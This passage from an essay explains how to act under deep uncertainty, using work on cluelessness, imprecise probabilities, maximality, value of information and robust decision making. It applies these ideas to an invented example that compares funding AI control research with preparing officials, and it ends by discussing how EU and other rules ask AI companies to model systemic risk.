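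For people who ignore small probabilities, the group's total probability matters in its own right, but it is hard to decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, future generations or intelligent aliens. If aliens count, a person's duty to help stop an asteroid could depend on whether beings in another galaxy face a similar choice. But leaving them out might lead people and aliens each to ignore a small chance that they should have taken together.

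## Acting when no single probability can be defended

A donor needs a probability to start from, whether she maximises expected value or ignores small chances. But she may be unable to say whether her chance of averting a catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a billion, or even whether she is more likely to avert one than to cause one. Some philosophers and policy analysts think she should then compare her options under every probability her evidence allows, instead of looking for the right one.

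Many people already choose in a way that fits no single probability. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that black is less likely than red, but the second suggests that black is more likely than red, since yellow wins under either bet.

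These people may be making a mistake. Or they may hold a set of probabilities, in which the chance of black ranges from zero to two thirds, and prefer bets whose odds they know.

### When an action might help or harm

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of an action. In the first, you help an old lady across the road and delay other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and what those children go on to do. These effects are far larger than the benefit to the old lady. But you have no reason to expect them to be better if you help than if you walk on, so they cancel in the calculation, like the imaginary risks of dropping a pencil.

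Malaria nets are harder to judge because there are reasons on both sides. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children. A larger population could damage the environment but could also produce more inventions. Greaves sees no obvious way to weigh these reasons and no principle that would make the odds 50–50. She explores the idea that a rational person would hold a set of probabilities here. She also accepts that the orthodox answer may be right, in which case each person should settle on precise probabilities and act on them.

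Mogensen compares the nets with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Nets do far more good in the short run. But by changing population and economic growth, they presumably also change the risk of human extinction a little, and with enough future lives at stake, even a tiny change could outweigh everything else. If the evidence allows some probabilities on which nets do more harm than good in the long run, an impartial donor might not be obliged to prefer them. Mogensen can't prove that the evidence is that ambiguous and relies on the reader's intuition. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them.

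A donor could respond by working on extinction risk directly. Mogensen doubts that this solves the problem, because nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims. He is right that this evidence is missing, though trials like the one with laboratory novices can sometimes test the earlier steps toward those aims.

### Why a small improvement may not settle it

Anthony DiGiovanni extends the problem to possibilities nobody has thought of. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that it can be rational to have indeterminate beliefs instead of acting on a best guess. In a summary also called *Cluelessness*, he concludes only that impartial altruism fails to guide our choices, not that nothing matters. People would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

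Chappell thinks a little confidence about long-term effects is enough to overcome cluelessness. We have some reason to expect good government and education to help the distant future, and a global nuclear war to harm it, while hardly anyone has reason to expect the opposite. If a person gives some weight to the view that we are clueless and some to the view that we can expect these effects, they should act on the second view, because the first favours neither side.

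Whether a donor should fund a project when she may be clueless about its effects depends on what being clueless means. Suppose she gives 90% weight to a view on which she has no idea what the project does, and 10% to a view on which it does 5 units of good. If "no idea" counts as zero, the project does 0.5 units of good in expectation and she should fund it. But if it means anywhere from 10 units of harm to 10 units of good, the combined estimate runs from 8.5 units of harm to 9.5 units of good, so she still can't say whether the project helps.

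DiGiovanni makes this point by noting that a small improvement to one of two options need not settle the choice for someone who cannot rank them. A person torn between jobs in two cities will probably still be torn if one employer adds $10 to the salary. If she had considered the jobs exactly equal, the $10 would have settled it. DiGiovanni accepts that Chappell's argument may work against a version of cluelessness that uses precise probabilities.

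DiGiovanni's logic is correct, but how wide to make the range is a matter of judgement, and Chappell can reasonably ask why it should always include serious harm. It seems perverse to say that we have no idea whether preventing a nuclear war would help humanity survive. This is much less perverse for one more paper on AI safety, which might help a company control its systems or release them sooner.

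In August 2026, the effective altruism movement's main forum, the EA Forum, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a week of replies to DiGiovanni. Another reply, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, recommends preferring simple, robust arguments to complex, fragile ones. This is a good way to dismiss far-fetched stories, but it won't always settle the matter, because opposing arguments can be equally simple, such as the argument that safety research makes AI easier to control and the argument that it makes AI easier to sell.

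### Four rules applied to one choice

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the choice of probabilities. Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes. Option A is research on controlling AI systems, and option B prepares officials to respond when an AI system causes damage. Analysts have three causal models of how companies would respond to the research:

- In the adoption model, companies use the research and release their systems no sooner.
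- In the duplication model, companies would have done most of the research anyway.
- In the speed-up model, the research leads companies to release dangerous systems sooner.

The numbers below are invented. They give the risk reduction in hundredths of a percentage point. A figure of 50 means the risk falls by half a percentage point, and a negative figure means it rises.

| | Adoption | Duplication | Speed-up |
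|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50 | 5 | −20 |
| Option B | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the government gives the models probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it can calculate the expected risk reduction. For option A this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 22.5. The other rules below don't use these weights.

| | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret | At least 5 in every model? |
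|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 22.5 | −20 | 28 | No |
| Option B | 10.6 | 8 | 38 | Yes |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 50 | No |
| Choice | A | B | A | B |

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same model. In the speed-up model, a government that chose A would raise the risk by 20 when B would have lowered it by 8, so its regret would be 28. In the adoption model, a government that chose B would have a regret of 38, because A would have lowered the risk by 50 instead of 12. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret therefore chooses A, even though A could raise the risk.

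Expected value is the best of these rules if the weights are well founded, because it uses everything the government knows. Choosing the option with the best worst result protects against mistaken weights, but it takes no account of how much A could achieve. If A lowered the risk by 5,000 in the adoption model instead of 50, the government would still choose B under this rule. Requiring at least 5 in every model has a similar weakness, since an option gets no credit for doing better than 5.

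### When the weights are a range

Now suppose the analysts agree on a probability of 30% for the duplication model but can only narrow the adoption model to between 10% and 60%. The speed-up model gets the remaining probability.

| Probability of the adoption model | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.5 | 9.0 |
| 32% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 10.6 |
| 60% | 29.5 | 11.0 |

The analysts can't rank A against B, because B is better at the low end of the range and A is better at the high end. They can't rank A against doing nothing either. But B is better than doing nothing throughout the range, and would be for any weights on these three models, so the government can act despite disagreement about the probabilities.

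The table also illustrates DiGiovanni's point about small improvements. If A improved by 1 in every model, its expected value would run from −4.5 to 30.5, and the analysts still couldn't rank A against B. A would have to improve by more than 14.5 in every model to be better than B across the whole range.

Mogensen focuses on the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. In the example, the rule allows A and B but forbids doing nothing. Greaves also considers a stricter rule that allows an option only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any probability in the set. That rule forbids all three options, so a government that has to choose one cannot follow it.

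Maximality can also be too permissive. Suppose a compromise programme lowers the risk by 20 in the adoption model, 5 in the duplication model and 0 in the speed-up model. Its expected value is 3.5 at the low end of the range and 13.5 at the high end. Either A or B beats it at every probability in the range, but neither beats it across the whole range, so maximality allows it. Mogensen mentions a stricter rule that would exclude the compromise by requiring an option to be best on at least one probability in the set. He thinks that rule has its own problems, partly because it would forbid the common choices in Ellsberg's puzzle.

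Maximality can also lead people to turn down a sure gain. In an example Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone knows she will be offered two bets in a row. Say the first pays $15 if tomorrow is dry and costs $10 if it rains, while the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if she thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, either bet could be a bad one on its own, and maximality allows her to refuse each in turn. A funder who judges each grant separately could make the same mistake by rejecting two projects that would reliably do good together. The obvious remedy is to evaluate the two projects jointly.

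### What it is worth to find out

Instead of choosing a rule for acting without knowing which model is right, the government could try to find out. If it knew before choosing, it would pick A if the adoption model were right and B if either of the other two were. With the original weights, the expected reduction would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 29.6. Without the information, the highest expected reduction is 22.5, so perfect information is worth 7.1, or about 0.07 percentage points of risk.

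Most of this value comes from learning whether the speed-up model is right. A study that settled only that question would raise the expected reduction to 28.1, a gain of 5.6 out of the 7.1. Settling only whether the duplication model is right would add 1.5. The government should therefore first study whether safety research leads companies to release systems sooner. It could not have identified this priority from the probability of catastrophe or the single figure of 22.5.

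However, if the study delayed the programme enough to reduce the effect of both options by more than about 24%, the government would do better to choose A at once. Real studies also give imperfect answers, which are worth less than perfect ones.

The value of information also depends on the weights. Over the range from 10% to 60%, perfect information is worth between about 4 and 12, and it is worth most where A and B are closest. But it is worth nothing to someone who cares only about the worst result in the table, because option B already guarantees 8, and 8 is the best possible result in the speed-up model. Mogensen reports a stranger result by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who found that people who judge options by their lowest expected value may sometimes have to pay to avoid free information.

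### Testing a policy in many futures

Real problems have far more than three possible models. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for such problems called robust decision making. It uses a computer to simulate how each policy would perform in many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) explains the method using a study by Robalino and Lempert of policies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

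Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model in which many simulated people choose how to use energy, and those choices affect the economy and people's later choices. They set plausible ranges for the uncertain inputs, such as how strongly energy costs affect economic growth. The ranges allowed too many combinations to examine, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.

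Next they identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the others at their average values. They calculated each policy's regret in each simulated future. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and if either the technology became much more productive as its use grew or people learned about it by adopting it. They also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the standard assumptions. The combination was best when both probabilities were moderate or high.

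This is more useful to a government than a single forecast because it shows which facts would change the decision. But Robalino and Lempert studied simulated policies, so their work does not show that the method improves governments' decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet know whether it improves long-term policy, because the method is too new for anyone to have seen its long-term results.

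The method can also help people find new options. Thorstad's *Institutional decision-making heuristics* describes planners who compare designs for a flood wall, learn how each one fails, and then devise better ones. In the AI example, analysts might notice that A does harm only in the speed-up model and offer the research only to companies that agree not to bring their releases forward. Suppose this version lowers the risk by 35, 6 and 5 in the three models. Its expected value is 20.3, nearly as high as A's, its largest regret is only 15, and it meets the requirement of at least 5 in every model.

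### Good enough in as many cases as possible

People who use robust decision making often recommend a rule called robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Requiring at least 5 in every model is a strict version of this rule.

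Mogensen and Thorstad defend aiming for "good enough" by comparing the probabilities in a set to voters. Suppose 60% favour combining a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone then proposes a second combination with a larger subsidy, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the tax wins with 40%. This seems wrong, because most voters still prefer either combination to the tax. Letting each voter approve every acceptable option avoids the problem.

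But the result of counting models depends on which ones are counted separately. Suppose a regret of 10 or less is good enough. Option A meets that standard in the adoption and duplication models, and option B meets it in the duplication and speed-up models, so they tie. If an analyst splits the adoption model into two versions with the same results, A wins three to two, but B wins if she splits the speed-up model instead. Counting every model equally has the same effect as giving each one the same probability, although the rule was meant for people who could not defend any probabilities.

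Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. Someone can hold a set of probabilities without believing that one of them is correct, so weighting the members of the set need not mean giving each one a probability of being true. They admit that this answer is harder to use when people count possible states of the world, because exactly one of them is real. The same problem arises with causal models if one of them is supposed to be right.

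Looking only at the worst result avoids counting models, but the answer still depends on which models are on the list. Suppose that in a fourth model, preparing officials makes them overconfident, so B raises the risk by 10. Doing nothing then has the best worst result. Anyone who leaves this model out has decided that it is too implausible to matter, which is a judgement about its probability.

Ranges have the same problem at their boundaries. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that plausible probabilities shade gradually into implausible ones, so a small, arbitrary change in the boundary can change which options maximality allows. If the lowest acceptable probability for the adoption model is 31%, the government may choose either A or B. If it is 33%, A is better throughout the range, so the government must choose A.

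The decision therefore still depends on probabilities, but in a weaker form. It is easier to judge that a model deserves serious attention than to decide whether its probability is 20% or 35%, and sometimes the weaker judgement is enough. It was enough to show that B is better than doing nothing, but not to choose between A and B.

### What governments can ask for

Narayanan and Kapoor reject precise probabilities of AI extinction as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they instead recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to become better at responding to new evidence.

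This is sensible advice for choosing a first set of policies. A stronger health system, for example, would save lives in ordinary epidemics even if nobody released an engineered virus. But a reader of their essay asks whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Suppose a restriction on AI costs $10 billion and has $4 billion of everyday benefits. It fails their test, but it could be well worth the money if the risk is high and the restriction lowers it substantially. A government that applied the test strictly would reject every measure that is worth its cost only because it protects against an existential catastrophe.

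Another reader objects that policymakers need to estimate what an intervention would cause. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero, even though the deflections would still be necessary. A range of estimates has the same defect as a single estimate if it covers only the risk and not the effect of the policy. To choose a policy, a government also has to compare causal models, as in the choice between A and B.

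Some governments have started to ask companies for such models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on companies that sign it to estimate and model systemic risks. This part of the code covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. They add that a California law and the commitments 16 AI developers made at a summit in Seoul also leave most details of risk assessment open.

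The lack of a definition matters because honest analysts can summarise the same work very differently. A company that funded option A could report an expected risk reduction of 22.5, or it could report that A raises the risk by 20 in one of three credible models. A regulator who saw only the first figure would not know there was anything to investigate. The regulator would learn more by asking for the result under each serious model and the evidence that would show which model is right. Jackson and colleagues also want independent evaluation and institutions that keep the models up to date, since a company has an interest in leaving out the model in which its work does harm.
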